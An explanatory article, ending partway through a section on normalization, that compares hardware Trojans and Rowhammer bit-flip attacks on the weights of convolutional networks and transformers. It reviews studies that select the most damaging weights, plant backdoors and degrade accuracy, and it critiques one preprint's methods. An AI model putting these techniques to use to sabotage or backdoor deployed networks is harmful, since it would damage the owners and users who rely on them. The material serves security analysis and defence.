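# Hardware-Level Weight Attacks on Transformers and Convolutional Networks Compared

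## What is a hardware-level attack on a network's weights?

A neural network stores what it has learned in numbers called weights. A small image classifier has tens of thousands of them, and a large language model has billions. A hardware-level weight attack changes some of these numbers inside the machine that runs the network. The attacker either hides a malicious circuit in the chip or causes errors in its memory. The network then computes with the wrong weights, even though the training data can be clean and the model file on the owner's disk intact.

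A hardware-level attack can damage a network by changing very few of its weights. In *Robust Stealthy High-Impact Malicious Hardware Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Frman, Moulood and colleagues (2026) describe a way to find the few weights whose alteration hurts a network most, and a circuit that would alter them. They measured the damage in simulation on small convolutional networks, which classify images, and on multilayer perceptrons, which are simpler still. They did not test transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, because they think attention has different sensitivity patterns. A weight's sensitivity is how much the network's loss or accuracy changes when that weight changes. Their results therefore don't show whether the method would also ruin a transformer, what it would require there, or which protections would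 still work.

### The parts of the two architectures

An artificial neuron multiplies each input $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds up the products together with one more learned number, the bias $b$, and passes the sum through a simple function $f$:

$$o = f\Big(\sum_i w_i x_i + b\Big)$$

A layer is many such neurons side by side, and a network is a stack of layers, each fed by the one before. A multilayer perceptron has no other parts. The formula gives the error caused by altering one weight. Setting $w_i$ to zero removes $w_i x_i$ from the sum, and flipping its sign subtracts $2w_i x_i$. The error scales with both the weight and the input, so losing a large weight does more damage on an input that is often active than on one that is usually zero.

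A convolutional layer needs fewer weights because it reuses them across the image. It has small grids of weights called kernels, often three by three, and slides each kernel across the image, computing a weighted sum with the same weights at every position. One kernel may respond to horizontal edges, another to a patch of colour. On an image of 28 by 28 pixels, a three-by-three kernel fits in 676 positions, so each of its nine weights is used 676 times. Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, show that because of this reuse, flipping the sign of one large weight in a kernel that detects horizontal edges drastically changes the layer's edge map, and every later layer works from the corrupted map.

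A transformer works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector of numbers for each token. It passes these vectors through a series of identical blocks. *TrojanLoC* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes each block as an attention module that mixes information between token positions, followed by a small feed-forward network that processes the result.

Attention uses four weight matrices. The query, key and value matrices turn each token's vector into three new vectors. The block compares a token's query with the keys of the tokens it can attend to, converts the results into shares that add up to one, and uses those shares to average the value vectors. The output matrix maps the average back into the form the rest of the network uses. The feed-forward part has two matrices, or three in many recent models. It widens the vector, applies a nonlinear function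 and narrows the vector again. In the classic design, its matrices hold about two thirds of a block's weights.

Normalization rescales each token's vector to a standard size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. Residual connections add the attention module's input to its output, and do the same for the feed-forward network, so a token's vector is a running sum that passes through the model. An error added to the sum in an early block carries into all the later ones, but so does the undamaged part of the signal.

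Transformers also reuse their weights, once per token instead of once per image position. *AttentionBreaker* (2024) illustrates how an error spreads with the example of a single flipped bit in a query matrix. The flip distorts one coordinate of every token's query, which affects every comparison with a key and therefore the mixture of values that the attention module outputs. A corrupted query weight mostly redirects attention, because each token's attention shares still add up to one. An error in a value weight has no such limit and passes into the output in proportion to its size.

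### Trojans in the chip and faults in the memory

A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuit that stays inactive until some condition occurs. It has a trigger, which detects that condition, and a payload, which does the damage. Its designer makes the condition rare so that ordinary testing never produces it. Xiao and colleagues list the stages at which a Trojan can enter: the specification, the hardware code that describes the design, the network of logic gates derived from that code, the physical layout, and manufacture.

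A single firm seldom controls all of these. Clements and Lao (2018), in *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks*, trace the exposure to the fabless business model, in which the company that designs a chip pays another to make it. Frman and colleagues list as possible attackers an employee or contractor with access to the design files, a foundry, and a vendor of ready-made design blocks. They assume that the attacker knows the network's structure and weights, and that the owner tests the finished chip while the Trojan is dormant. They also list firmware updates after deployment, which doesn't fit well with their own definition, because an update cannot add gates to a finished chip unless it is a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), which loads its circuit as data.

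A weight attack in the narrow sense changes a network's parameters in storage or on their way to the multiplier. A Trojan in an AI chip can also attack a network without changing its weights. *FINN-Tro* (2026) adds malicious logic while software is generating the accelerator's design. The logic tampers with the last layer's results but leaves the trained weights unchanged, and the attack worked on a real circuit board. *HAMLOCK* (2025) splits the attack between a slightly altered model and a Trojan in the hardware.

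An attacker who takes the memory route needs no role in making the chip. While a network runs, its weights usually sit in DRAM, a type of memory that stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, with the cells arranged in rows. The charge leaks, so the memory refreshes every row at short intervals, 32 milliseconds or less in the GDDR6 memory of many graphics cards. Rowhammer exploits this leak to change a victim's data without writing to it. The attacker accesses one row repeatedly and very fast, which drains charge from the rows next to it. If a cell in those rows loses enough charge before its next refresh, its bit flips from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0.

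The attacker can be an ordinary customer of a cloud service. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) assumes a user without special rights who shares a graphics processor (GPU) with the victim in alternating time slices. The attack produced eight bit flips on an NVIDIA A6000. These were the first induced on a discrete GPU, and a single flip in a weight could reduce the accuracy of five well-known convolutional classifiers by between 56% and 80%.

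Eight flips is few, and for a while that result supported the view that GPU memory was a minor worry. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) have since counted between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four workstation cards, including the A6000. On the A6000 they also got past the error-correcting code that NVIDIA recommends as a defence, which repairs one flipped bit in a short stretch of memory and detects two. In that attack they took over the machine and did not damage a model, but an attacker with full rights on a machine can overwrite weights without hammering memory. Galil and colleagues list software with such rights among the ways to reach stored parameters, along with compromised firmware and peripherals that write to memory directly.

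Both teams, however, hammered GDDR6 cards, so their flip counts do not carry over directly to data-centre processors such as the A100 and H100, which use a different kind of memory, HBM. Rowhammer also "has not been reported in the wild", according to Sims in the trade-press article *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs*.

An attacker who builds a hardware Trojan can pick the exact weights to alter, but must do so before the chip ships, and the circuit then stays for the life of the chip. A Rowhammer attacker can wait until a particular model is in service, but which bits they can flip depends on which memory cells are weak and what the victim has stored in them. The flipped bits remain until someone reloads the weights.

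### What one flipped bit does

How far a flip moves a weight depends on the number format. FP32, the 32-bit floating-point format, works like scientific notation in base two. One bit $s$ gives the sign, eight bits $e$ the exponent and 23 bits $m$, the mantissa, the digits:

$$w = (-1)^s \times 2^{\,e-127} \times \left(1 + \frac{m}{2^{23}}\right)$$

For the weight 1.5, $s$ is 0, $e$ is 127 and $m$ is half of $2^{23}$, which gives $1 \times 2^0 \times 1.5$. Flipping the sign bit changes the weight to −1.5. Flipping the lowest mantissa bit adds $2^{-23}$, about one ten-millionth, which is too small to noticeably affect any network.

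Flipping the top exponent bit of 1.5 raises $e$ from 127 to 255, which is eight ones in binary. The floating-point standard reserves that pattern for infinity and NaN ("not a number"). Here the result is NaN, and any sum that includes a NaN is also NaN, so the error can spread through all later computations. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (Lin, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives about $3.1 \times 10^{38}$ for this flip. That is wrong for 1.5, but the order of magnitude is right for slightly smaller weights. For a weight of 0.75, the flip raises the exponent field from 126 to 254, and the result is about $2.6 \times 10^{38}$. Training leaves nearly all weights below 1 in magnitude. Their top exponent bit is 0, and setting it to 1 multiplies the weight by $2^{128}$.

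FP16 and BF16 both store a weight in 16 bits, but flipping the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 changes the weight far more in BF16. FP16 has five exponent bits and ten mantissa bits, so this flip multiplies a small weight by $2^{16}$, or 65,536. A weight of 0.02 becomes roughly 1,311, which is far larger than a normal weight but still finite and far below what FP32 allows. BF16, a common format for language models, keeps all eight of FP32's exponent bits and cuts the mantissa to seven bits, so the same flip multiplies the weight by $2^{128}$, as it does in FP32.

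Quantization stores weights in still fewer bits. In the common 8-bit scheme, INT8, each weight is stored as a whole number between −128 and 127, which the hardware multiplies by a scale, or step size, shared by a group of weights. If the step is 1/64, the weight 1.5 is stored as 96. INT8 numbers have no exponent bits, and the worst single flip is of the top bit. In two's complement, the usual encoding for signed integers and the one *TBT* (2019) uses for its quantized networks, that flip shifts the number by 128, so 96 becomes −32 and the weight becomes −0.5.

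| Format | Sign, exponent and mantissa bits | 1.5 after a flip of the sign bit (INT8: top bit) | After a flip of the top exponent bit | After a flip of the lowest bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1, 8, 23 | −1.5 | NaN | 1.5000001 |
| FP16 | 1, 5, 10 | −1.5 | NaN | 1.501 |
| BF16 | 1, 8, 7 | −1.5 | NaN | 1.508 |
| INT8, step 1/64 | 8-bit integer | −0.5 | no exponent | 1.516 |

Quantization limits the damage a bit flip can do. In this example, whichever bit flips, the 8-bit weight stays between −2 and 1.98 and moves by at most 128 steps. But a weight stored as 6 (about 0.09) can still become −122 (about −1.9), roughly twenty times its original magnitude. The step size also depends on the largest weight in the group. Transformers have some outlier weights, and a single one increases the possible error for every weight in its group. The bound assumes that the step size, which is stored in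 memory in a wider format, is intact.

The table also shows that a "sign flip" is a different operation in different number formats. Frman and colleagues change $w$ to $-w$ by flipping the weight's most significant bit. This works in floating-point formats, but in a two's-complement integer the same flip gives a different number, which is much more damaging for small weights. They acknowledge that the effect may be stronger or weaker in quantized networks and propose tests on real 8-bit hardware as a next step.

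### Random faults, chosen faults and backdoors

Memory errors also occur without any attacker, and networks tolerate many of them. Galil and colleagues flipped the signs of randomly selected weights in 48 image models and found that for many architectures even 100,000 flips did not consistently reduce accuracy. Two well-chosen sign flips eliminated 99.8% of the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional classifier. The harm therefore depends almost entirely on which weights are flipped, so a method for ranking weights is useful to both attackers and defenders.

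Their random test covered only sign bits, so it supports calling random sign flips harmless, but the arithmetic above suggests caution about extending that description to random flips in general. A fault that is equally likely to strike any bit of an FP32 weight has a one-in-32 chance of hitting the top exponent bit, and flipping that bit in almost any weight is enough to damage the network.

Attackers may also want either to degrade the network's performance overall or to install a backdoor. A backdoored network works normally except on inputs that carry a secret mark, for which it gives the answer the attacker has chosen. *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* (Jin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) calls these backdoors Trojans, however they got into the network, so they can be confused with Trojans in circuits.

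Both hardware Trojans and memory faults can be used either to plant a backdoor or to degrade accuracy. Clements and Lao used a hardware Trojan to build a backdoor. By tampering with an average of 0.03% of the neurons in one layer of a seven-layer convolutional network, they made it assign a selected image of a handwritten digit to a class of their choosing, and the attack did not show up on the test data. *TBT* creates a backdoor by flipping a few weight bits in memory. *GPUHammer* used memory faults only to degrade accuracy, which is also the aim of the sensitivity-based Trojans. In *Tiny Changes, Big Drops*, Grimsholm, Westergren and colleagues argue that a gradual loss of accuracy is the more insidious threat. *Hidden Weaknesses*, IEEE's summary of their work, explains that a backdoor shows sharp, recognizable behaviour once triggered, whereas a system in slow decline still seems to function.

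### Measures of damage

For classifiers the basic measure is accuracy, the share of inputs that the network labels correctly. Galil and colleagues define accuracy reduction as the share of the original accuracy that an attack removes:

$$\text{AR} = \frac{\text{accuracy before} - \text{accuracy after}}{\text{accuracy before}}$$

Relative to the original accuracy, a fall from 80% to 40% is a reduction of 50%. Frman and colleagues use the same term for the difference in percentage points, which makes their figures look smaller. When they zeroed the selected weights of a network that predicts heart disease, its accuracy fell from 89% to 56%. They report this as 33%, but the drop is 37% of the original accuracy.

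Even the 37% reduction understates the damage. The task has two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%, and a network at 56% has lost most of its use. ImageNet has a thousand classes, so guessing scores 0.1% and reductions can exceed 99%. Comparing reductions across tasks without accounting for the number of classes makes networks with few classes look more robust than they are.

Language models produce text, and for that the usual measure is perplexity. The model assigns a probability $p_i$ to each token that actually comes next in a test text of $N$ tokens, and

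$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\Big)$$

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one eighth would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight tokens. Lower is better, and the minimum is 1. There is no maximum, and a damaged model that is confidently wrong can score far worse than one that assigns equal probability to every token in its vocabulary. Accuracy cannot fall below zero, so it has no equivalent to a thousandfold rise in perplexity. To compare a damaged language model with a damaged image classifier, researchers have to give the language model questions with right and wrong answers and measure its accuracy.

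## How do sensitivity-based Trojans work on convolutional networks?

The designer of a sensitivity-based Trojan has to know which weights to attack before designing the circuit, so most of the method is a search for those weights. The search that Frman and colleagues propose follows several years of attacks on image classifiers, in which researchers learned that a few well-chosen changes can ruin a network.

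### Earlier attacks on image classifiers

Clements and Lao altered the outputs of neurons, not the weights. They chose the input that would trigger the Trojan, calculated how strongly each neuron in a layer influenced the network's answer to that input, and changed the most influential neurons until the answer changed. They needed the network and that input, but no training or test data. Their abstract reports changing 0.03% of neurons, or about two of the 5,880 in the fifth layer, and their detailed results give this figure for the easier goal of causing any wrong answer. Making the network assign an ordinary-looking image to a class they chose required changing 0.39%, or about 23 neurons.

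This kind of attack corrupts the network's output for one input. To lower overall accuracy, an attacker has to find the parts of the network that matter for most inputs.

In *Terminal Brain Damage*, Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) searched for such parts by brute force. They studied 19 image classifiers with FP32 weights. On the eight smallest, they flipped every bit of every weight and measured the accuracy after each flip. Testing the largest network this way would have taken about 942 days, so they tested only a sample of its weights and flipped only the bit that had proved most dangerous. In most of the networks, 40–50% of the weights contained a bit whose flip reduced accuracy by more than a tenth of its original value. The damage came mainly from flips in exponent bits, which can make a weight enormous.

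The share of vulnerable weights is close to half because of the activation function, the function $f$ that each neuron applies to its sum. The usual choice, ReLU, turns every negative number into zero, so an enormous positive weight sends an enormous value into the next layer, while an enormous negative weight usually produces a harmless zero. When Hong and colleagues used a function that lets negative values through, the share in their basic digit classifier rose from 50% to 99%.

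With that many vulnerable weights, an attacker hardly needs to search for one. Quantization removes the exponent bits, and in the same team's tests on handwritten digits, it cut the share of vulnerable weights from 50% to 1–2%.

Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, showed that a search can still find the weak points of a quantized network. The search uses the gradient of the loss. The loss measures how wrong the network's answers are, and training reduces it. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as a weight or bit changes. In each round, the search picks the bit with the largest gradient in each layer, tries flipping each of these bits separately, and measures the resulting loss. It keeps the flip that raises the loss most and starts the next round from the damaged network.

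Flipping 13 of 93 million bits reduced the ImageNet accuracy of ResNet-18, a convolutional classifier with 8-bit weights, from 69.8% to 0.1%, which is chance. A hundred random flips lowered it by less than one percentage point. ResNet-50 needed 11 flips and the older AlexNet needed 17. Rakin and colleagues gave the attacker a few hundred images without labels and treated the undamaged network's predictions as correct.

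### The damage from one altered weight

Basic calculus gives an estimate of how much harm a change to a weight will do. Suppose an attacker changes one weight by an amount $\delta$ and leaves all the others alone. For small changes, the rise in the loss is approximately

$$\Delta L \approx g\,\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}H\delta^2$$

Here $g$ is the gradient and $H$ is the curvature, or second derivative, which describes how sharply the loss bends upward as the weight moves. Training stops near a minimum of the loss, where $g$ is close to zero, so the first term nearly vanishes and the damage depends mainly on the curvature.

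Zeroing a weight means $\delta = -w$. A sign flip moves the weight twice as far, from $w$ through zero to $-w$, so $\delta = -2w$. Putting these into the formula gives

$$\Delta L_{\text{zero}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}w^2H \qquad\qquad \Delta L_{\text{flip}} \approx 2w^2H$$

Flipping a weight's sign raises the loss four times as much as zeroing it, because the flip changes the weight by twice as much and the loss grows with the square of the change. For a weight of 0.8 with a curvature of 5, zeroing raises the loss by $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.64 \times 5 = 1.6$, and a sign flip raises it by 6.4.

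For most classifiers, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the right label. A rise of 1.6 in the loss divides that probability by about 5, and a rise of 6.4 divides it by about 600. If the probability for an image started at 90%, it would fall to 18% after the zeroing and to 0.15% after the sign flip.

The formula holds only for small changes, and a change from 0.8 to −0.8 is too large, so it would be wrong to read 6.4 as a forecast.

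The sensitivity score works better for ranking weights. It depends on both a weight's size and the curvature of the loss around it, so a small weight can rank above a large one if the curvature is high enough. An attacker could rank weights by size alone only if curvature hardly varied between them.

Weights also interact. When an attacker changes two weights at once, the estimate gains a term for the pair:

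$$\Delta L \approx \tfrac{1}{2}H_{11}\delta_1^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}H_{22}\delta_2^2 + H_{12}\,\delta_1\delta_2$$

If two weights are both 0.8 and each has a curvature of 5, zeroing either one raises the loss by 1.6. If $H_{12}$ is 4, zeroing both raises it by 5.76, well above the 3.2 from adding the individual increases. If $H_{12}$ is −4, zeroing both raises it by only 0.64, because the two errors largely cancel. Choosing the weights that are most harmful individually therefore may not give the most harmful group.

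The formula also shows a weakness in ranking weights by gradient. With a gradient of 0.05 and a curvature of 5, the gradient term is larger than the curvature term only for changes below 0.02. For larger changes, the curvature term dominates, and a gradient ranking ignores it. Rakin and colleagues partly avoid this problem by measuring the loss after each trial flip. Gradients are also larger in their later rounds, because earlier flips have already moved the network away from its minimum.

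### Searching by groups

Frman and colleagues call their method Sensitivity-Based Weight Selection (SBWS). It works through the network one layer at a time and splits each layer's weights into groups of 100. In a copy of the network, it zeroes a group or flips all its signs, then measures the accuracy on validation examples. If the accuracy falls by more than half a percentage point, it keeps the group, cuts it in two and tests each half the same way. The halving continues until single weights remain, and these become the Trojan's targets.

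In a layer of 10,000 weights with one critical weight, the group search needs 100 measurements to find the right group and about 14 more to find the weight, while testing each weight individually would take 10,000. Frman and colleagues report that, on small models, the group search took 65 seconds and caused an average drop of 37.4 points, while the exhaustive search took 780 seconds and caused an average drop of 39.8 points. Lowering the threshold to a tenth of a point nearly doubled the running time, raised the average number of selected weights from 6.2 to 8.4, and increased the average drop to 40.2 points.

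The reported time complexity is $O(\log N \times G)$ for a network of $N$ weights and $G$ starting groups. At 100 weights per group, $G$ grows in proportion to $N$, so the running time grows at least in proportion to $N$ too. A model with seven billion weights would need 70 million accuracy measurements in the first pass alone.

Measuring accuracy directly has an advantage over the calculus because it captures the full effect of zeroing weights or flipping their signs, including interactions within the group. But the search can miss those interactions when it halves the group. If two weights do harm only together and land in different halves, neither half may cross the threshold, and the search drops both. Frman and colleagues acknowledge a related gap for combinations of weights that start in different groups.

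### Results on five networks

Frman and colleagues tested five network-task pairings, two with multilayer perceptrons and three with convolutional networks. The tasks were distinguishing seven varieties of date fruit, predicting heart disease from 13 patient features, sorting small greyscale images of clothing into ten classes (Fashion-MNIST, used twice), and detecting cancer in tissue patches.

| Network and task | Chance | Accuracy before | After zeroing (number altered) | After sign flips (number altered) |
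|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, dates | 14% | 91.1% | 65% (7) | 54% (3) |
| Perceptron, heart disease | 50% | 89% | 56% (4) | 47% (2) |
| Perceptron, clothing | 10% | 88.7% | 83% (12) | 57% (12) |
| Convolutional, clothing | 10% | 92.7% | 56% (6) | 12.8% (2) |
| Convolutional, cancer | 50% | 91.9% | 59.8% (5) | 42.3% (6) |

Zeroing reduced accuracy by 26.7 percentage points on average, and sign flips reduced it by 48.1. Sign flips did more damage in every row, usually with fewer alterations. The second-order estimate predicts this direction, but the results can't confirm its factor of four, because the estimate concerns loss, and accuracy falls only when an answer changes from right to wrong. The number of alterations also differs between the two attacks in every row but one. In that row, the perceptron on clothing, zeroing reduced accuracy by 5.7 points and sign flips by 31.7.

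The two clothing classifiers are the most useful comparison because they do the same task. Two sign flips reduced the convolutional network's accuracy almost to chance, while twelve left the perceptron's at 57%. Weight reuse in the convolutional network would explain this well, since a first-layer weight in a perceptron acts on only one pixel.

Zeroing removed 85% of the heart-disease network's accuracy above chance and 44% of the convolutional clothing classifier's, although the clothing classifier had the larger raw drop. Frman and colleagues attribute the effect on the heart-disease network to tabular data, which they think concentrates the impact in a few places. Much of the effect may come from the task having only two possible answers.

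The cancer result after sign flips is 42.3%, below the roughly 50% that random guessing would produce on a large test set. A damaged network that gives every patch the same answer would be right only on the patches in that class. If the classes were split about 60 to 40, networks stuck on one answer or the other would score close to the 59.8% and 42.3% in the table. Frman and colleagues don't give the split, so this is a guess, but it would mean that both attacks had destroyed the classifier.

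For comparison, they also zeroed the same number of randomly chosen weights. This lowered accuracy by 9.3 points on average (range 4.2 to 12.4), although elsewhere they say random attacks reduce it by 12–20%. Zeroing selected weights rather than random ones did far more damage to the convolutional clothing classifier (36.7 points against 8.6), but made almost no difference for the perceptron on the same pictures (5.7 against 4.2). They report no such comparison for sign flips, the stronger of their two attacks.

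### Neurons, weights and 61 patients

The random baseline, which zeroed between four and twelve random weights, reduced accuracy by a surprisingly large 9.3 points on average. By comparison, Rakin and colleagues flipped 100 random bits in ResNet-18 and lost less than one point, and Galil and colleagues found that 100,000 random sign flips had little effect on many image models. Small networks have less redundancy, but a loss this large is still hard to explain.

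One possible explanation is that the attack altered whole neurons rather than single weights. Frman and colleagues count "neurons attacked" in their main results, then list the same numbers as weights when they compare their selection with a random one. A first-layer neuron that reads a picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 weights, so twelve such neurons have 9,408. Damaging a network by zeroing thousands of weights would be far less remarkable, and it would need a far bigger Trojan. At their estimate of 5 to 10 logic gates per targeted weight, 9,408 weights need at least 47,000 gates, while twelve weights need at most 120.

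The heart-disease figures come from a test set of only 61 patients, so the fall from 89% to 56% represents about 20 more wrong diagnoses. The margin of error is about 12 points either way, and neither 56% nor 47% clearly differs from guessing. Each patient accounts for 1.6 points, about three times the search's half-point threshold, so the search kept any group if altering it caused even one more wrong diagnosis.

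Frman and colleagues also write that they used one 20% split of each dataset both to select the weights and to measure the final damage. For heart disease, that would be the same 61 patients. This biases the results, contrary to what they believe, because a search fits the quirks of the examples it runs on. The bias is probably small for the large image sets. They repeated the experiment five times with little variation, but repetition doesn't remove the bias.

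The SBWS paper describes the method as gradient-based, but its published algorithm computes no gradient and only measures accuracy. This difference affects how much computation the attack needs and how to reproduce it, because one gradient calculation scores every weight at once, while each accuracy measurement scores only one group of weights.

A more serious conflict is that the algorithm needs a validation set, while Frman and colleagues assume the attacker has neither the training nor the test data, citing privacy laws as a reason. An attacker could perhaps substitute similar public data, or use the network's own answers as labels, as Rakin and colleagues did, but Frman and colleagues tested neither. Their results therefore apply to an attacker with better information than their threat model allows.

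The claim of novelty is also somewhat too broad, because *VAWS*, an earlier conference paper, had already used weight sensitivity to analyse how vulnerable neural networks are. Frman and colleagues support their claim to do more damage than earlier Trojans with a table of average accuracy drops, but those drops come from different networks and tasks. One entry comes from *Towards Hardware Trojan Resilient Convolutional Neural Networks Accelerators*, in which Sun, Halak and Kazmierski studied three compact networks on traffic signs.

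Peer reviewers might have caught several of these problems. Frman and colleagues posted the preprint on 5 June 2026, and no reviewed version seems to have appeared since.

### From simulation to a circuit board

The accuracy figures for SBWS all come from simulation. Frman and colleagues designed the Trojan's circuit separately and used chip-design tools to estimate its size. The circuit would add about 0.4% to the accelerator's area and 0.3% to its power use on a 45-nanometre process. They estimated that the trigger would fire on one in 100,000 inputs.

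That rarity helps the Trojan get through testing, but an owner who ran 10,000 test inputs would still have about a one-in-ten chance of setting it off, if those inputs behaved like the simulated ones. It also limits the harm in service, unless the damage outlasts the trigger. A 48-point loss of accuracy on one input in 100,000 would lower overall accuracy by about 0.0005 points. A weight that the Trojan has zeroed in a register would stay at zero until the chip next loads it, which may be moments later if the chip streams its weights from memory. Frman and colleagues did not test how long the damage lasts.

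Grimsholm and colleagues tested their Trojans on hardware. They presented the work at ISQED, an electronics-design conference, in April 2026, two months before the SBWS preprint. The idea was at least several months old by then. ISLAB/CAISR's *Sensitivity‑Aware Hardening and Run‑Time Detection of Stealthy Weight‑Drift Trojans in ML Accelerators* (2025), a proposal for a master's thesis on defences, cites a 2025 study of accuracy-degrading Trojans by two of the same researchers.

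Grimsholm and colleagues do use derivatives to rank weights, calculating $\partial L/\partial w_i$, the gradient of the loss with respect to each weight $w_i$. IEEE's summary describes the result as a ranking of all the model's weights by their effect on the loss. This takes much less computation than SBWS, but it has the weakness described above for large changes near a minimum. It works better for small changes, which suits the researchers' goal of reducing accuracy gradually.

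Researchers built six Trojans into an accelerator for LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, on an FPGA board. In the most damaging case, accuracy fell by 83.6 percentage points to 15.2%, which implies a starting accuracy of about 98.8%. The Trojans added at most 136 lookup tables (the basic logic cells of an FPGA), about 0.30% of the total, and drew less than 0.025 watts of extra power.

The overhead is about the same as in the SBWS estimate, but the evidence is stronger because the experiment ran on a board. The Trojan had to reach the weights where the circuit stores them, and the altered weights had to pass through the accelerator's arithmetic, while a simulation can skip both steps. Still, the experiment covers only one small network on one board, and adding a Trojan to an FPGA is much easier than getting one into a manufactured chip.

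The choice of hardware unit may matter as well as the choice of weight. Sun and colleagues found that Trojans in certain processing elements, the small units that do an accelerator's multiplications, were more harmful than Trojans elsewhere. Ranking weights by loss doesn't account for this.

### What the SBWS authors say about transformers

Frman and colleagues discuss transformers only as a limitation and as future work. They name BERT, which can classify text, among the models they did not evaluate. For text-generating "GPT-like models", they write that the attack "may require scaled SBWS to be feasible", but they do not explain what the scaled version would be. They add that quantization may reduce the effect. Their conclusion lists transformers among the architectures they may test next.

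*FINN-Tro* gives no measurement or citation for its view that attention has "different sensitivity patterns", and it doesn't say whether the difference would make transformers easier or harder to damage. Such a difference would be a better reason to test the method on transformers than to skip the test. The gap is specific to this method, since other researchers have written about Trojans in transformer hardware. *FINN-Tro* cites an *IEEE Micro* article by Dharavath and colleagues on attacks against transformer and convolutional accelerators.

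One of their arguments about convolutional networks may also apply poorly to transformers. They expect changes in early layers to do the most harm, because every later layer amplifies the error. Rakin and colleagues found support for this in VGG16, which has no residual connections. On a ten-class task, 20 bit flips in its first layer reduced accuracy to 10%, while 20 in its last layer left it at 85%. But in ResNets, which have residual connections as transformers do, the most harmful bits were spread fairly evenly through the network.

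The SBWS algorithm itself does not depend on convolution. It needs layers, groups of weights and a way to measure accuracy, and a BERT classifier has all of these. For a model that generates text, an attacker would have to replace accuracy with another measure, such as the rise in perplexity.

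## How do a transformer's weights differ from a convolutional network's?

Frman and colleagues expect attention to have its own sensitivity patterns but don't describe them. Other researchers have measured some of these patterns, mostly to find out why transformers are hard to train or how to compress them. Some of the differences from convolutional networks should make an altered weight more harmful in a transformer, and others should make it less harmful.

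### How often a weight acts

The first layer of ResNet-50 moves its kernels across a 224 × 224 pixel image in steps of two, so each weight acts at 112 × 112 = 12,544 positions. ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, cuts the same image into 14 × 14 = 196 patches, treats each patch as a token and adds a classification token, so each weight matrix in its blocks acts on 197 tokens. By this count, an altered weight in ResNet-50's first layer corrupts about 64 times as many values as one in ViT-B/16's blocks.

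First-layer weights are not typical of ResNet-50, though. The first layer has only about 9,400 of the network's 25.6 million weights. More than half are in the last group of layers, where the network has shrunk the image to seven by seven and a weight acts at only 49 positions. A typical weight in the vision transformer acts about four times as often.

Reusing a corrupted weight across positions increases the damage when the network later combines those positions. ResNet-50 averages the 49 positions of its final feature maps before it classifies the image. An error at one position is divided by 49 in that average, but the same error at all 49 positions keeps its full size.

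A language model uses a block's weights once for every token it processes, so a prompt of 2,000 tokens and an answer of 500 use each weight about 2,500 times. The model makes a separate prediction at each position rather than averaging the tokens into one answer. A corrupted weight therefore has more chances to cause an error in a longer text, but the added length doesn't multiply its effect on any one prediction. Errors pass between tokens only through attention, which uses the corrupted vectors of earlier tokens to compute those of later ones.

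Some weights in a language model are used much less often than others. The embedding table, which turns tokens into vectors, has one row for each entry in the vocabulary, and the model reads a row only when that token occurs. In a mixture of experts, each token passes through only a few of many parallel feed-forward blocks, called experts. If a model sends each token to 8 of 128 experts and spreads the load evenly, each expert's weights are used for one token in sixteen. An altered expert weight should therefore do less harm on average, but *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that a very small number of experts play a pivotal role in the model's computation.

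The damage also depends on how many products each neuron adds. If the products are similar in size and have random signs, a sum of $n$ products is typically about $\sqrt{n}$ times as large as one of them. Zeroing one weight then changes the sum by roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$ of its usual size, and flipping the weight's sign changes it by twice as much.

| Sum | Products | Rough change from zeroing one weight |
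|---|---|---|
| Three-by-three kernel on a greyscale image | 9 | 33% |
| ResNet-50, first layer | 147 | 8% |
| ViT-B/16, query, key or value matrix | 768 | 4% |
| Language model with vectors of 4,096 numbers | 4,096 | 1.6% |

By this measure, an ordinary weight matters far less in a language model than in a small image classifier. This difference comes from size, so an ordinary weight also matters less in large convolutional networks such as ResNet-50, where some sums in the last layers have 4,608 products. Frman and colleagues tested only small networks, so some of the fragility they found may disappear in any large network.

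### Normalization and the running sum

ResNet-50 and many other convolutional networks use batch normalization. During training, it measures the mean and variance of each channel (the output of one kernel) over a batch of images. At inference, it applies fixed values saved from training instead.

Transformers use layer normalization, which computes a new mean and variance for every token. Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, write out the calculation for a vector of $m$ numbers:

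$$\mu = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} x_j \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(x_j-\mu)^2 \qquad y_j = \gamma_j\,\frac{x_j-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + \beta_j$$

The scaling factor $\gamma_j$ and the bias $\beta_j$ are learned weights, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. At inference, batch normalization has the same form, but its $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are constants, so an error in $x$ can't change them.

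The vector (1, −1, 2, −2) has a mean of 0 and a variance of 2.5. The table shows the results when an altered weight changes the last number to 100, with every $\gamma$ at 1 and every $\beta$ at 0. For batch normalization, each channel has a saved mean of 0 and a saved variance of 2.5.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged vector, either method | 0.63 | −0.63 | 1.26 | −1.26 |
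| Damaged, batch normalization | 0.63 | −0.63 | 1.26 | 63.2 |
| Damaged, layer normalization | −0.57 | −0.62 | −0.55 | 1.73 |

Batch normalization leaves the three uncorrupted numbers alone and passes on the huge error. Layer normalization reduces the error to 1.73, but it also makes the uncorrupted numbers almost identical. The gap between the first two falls from 1.26 to 0.05, which removes most of the information in them.

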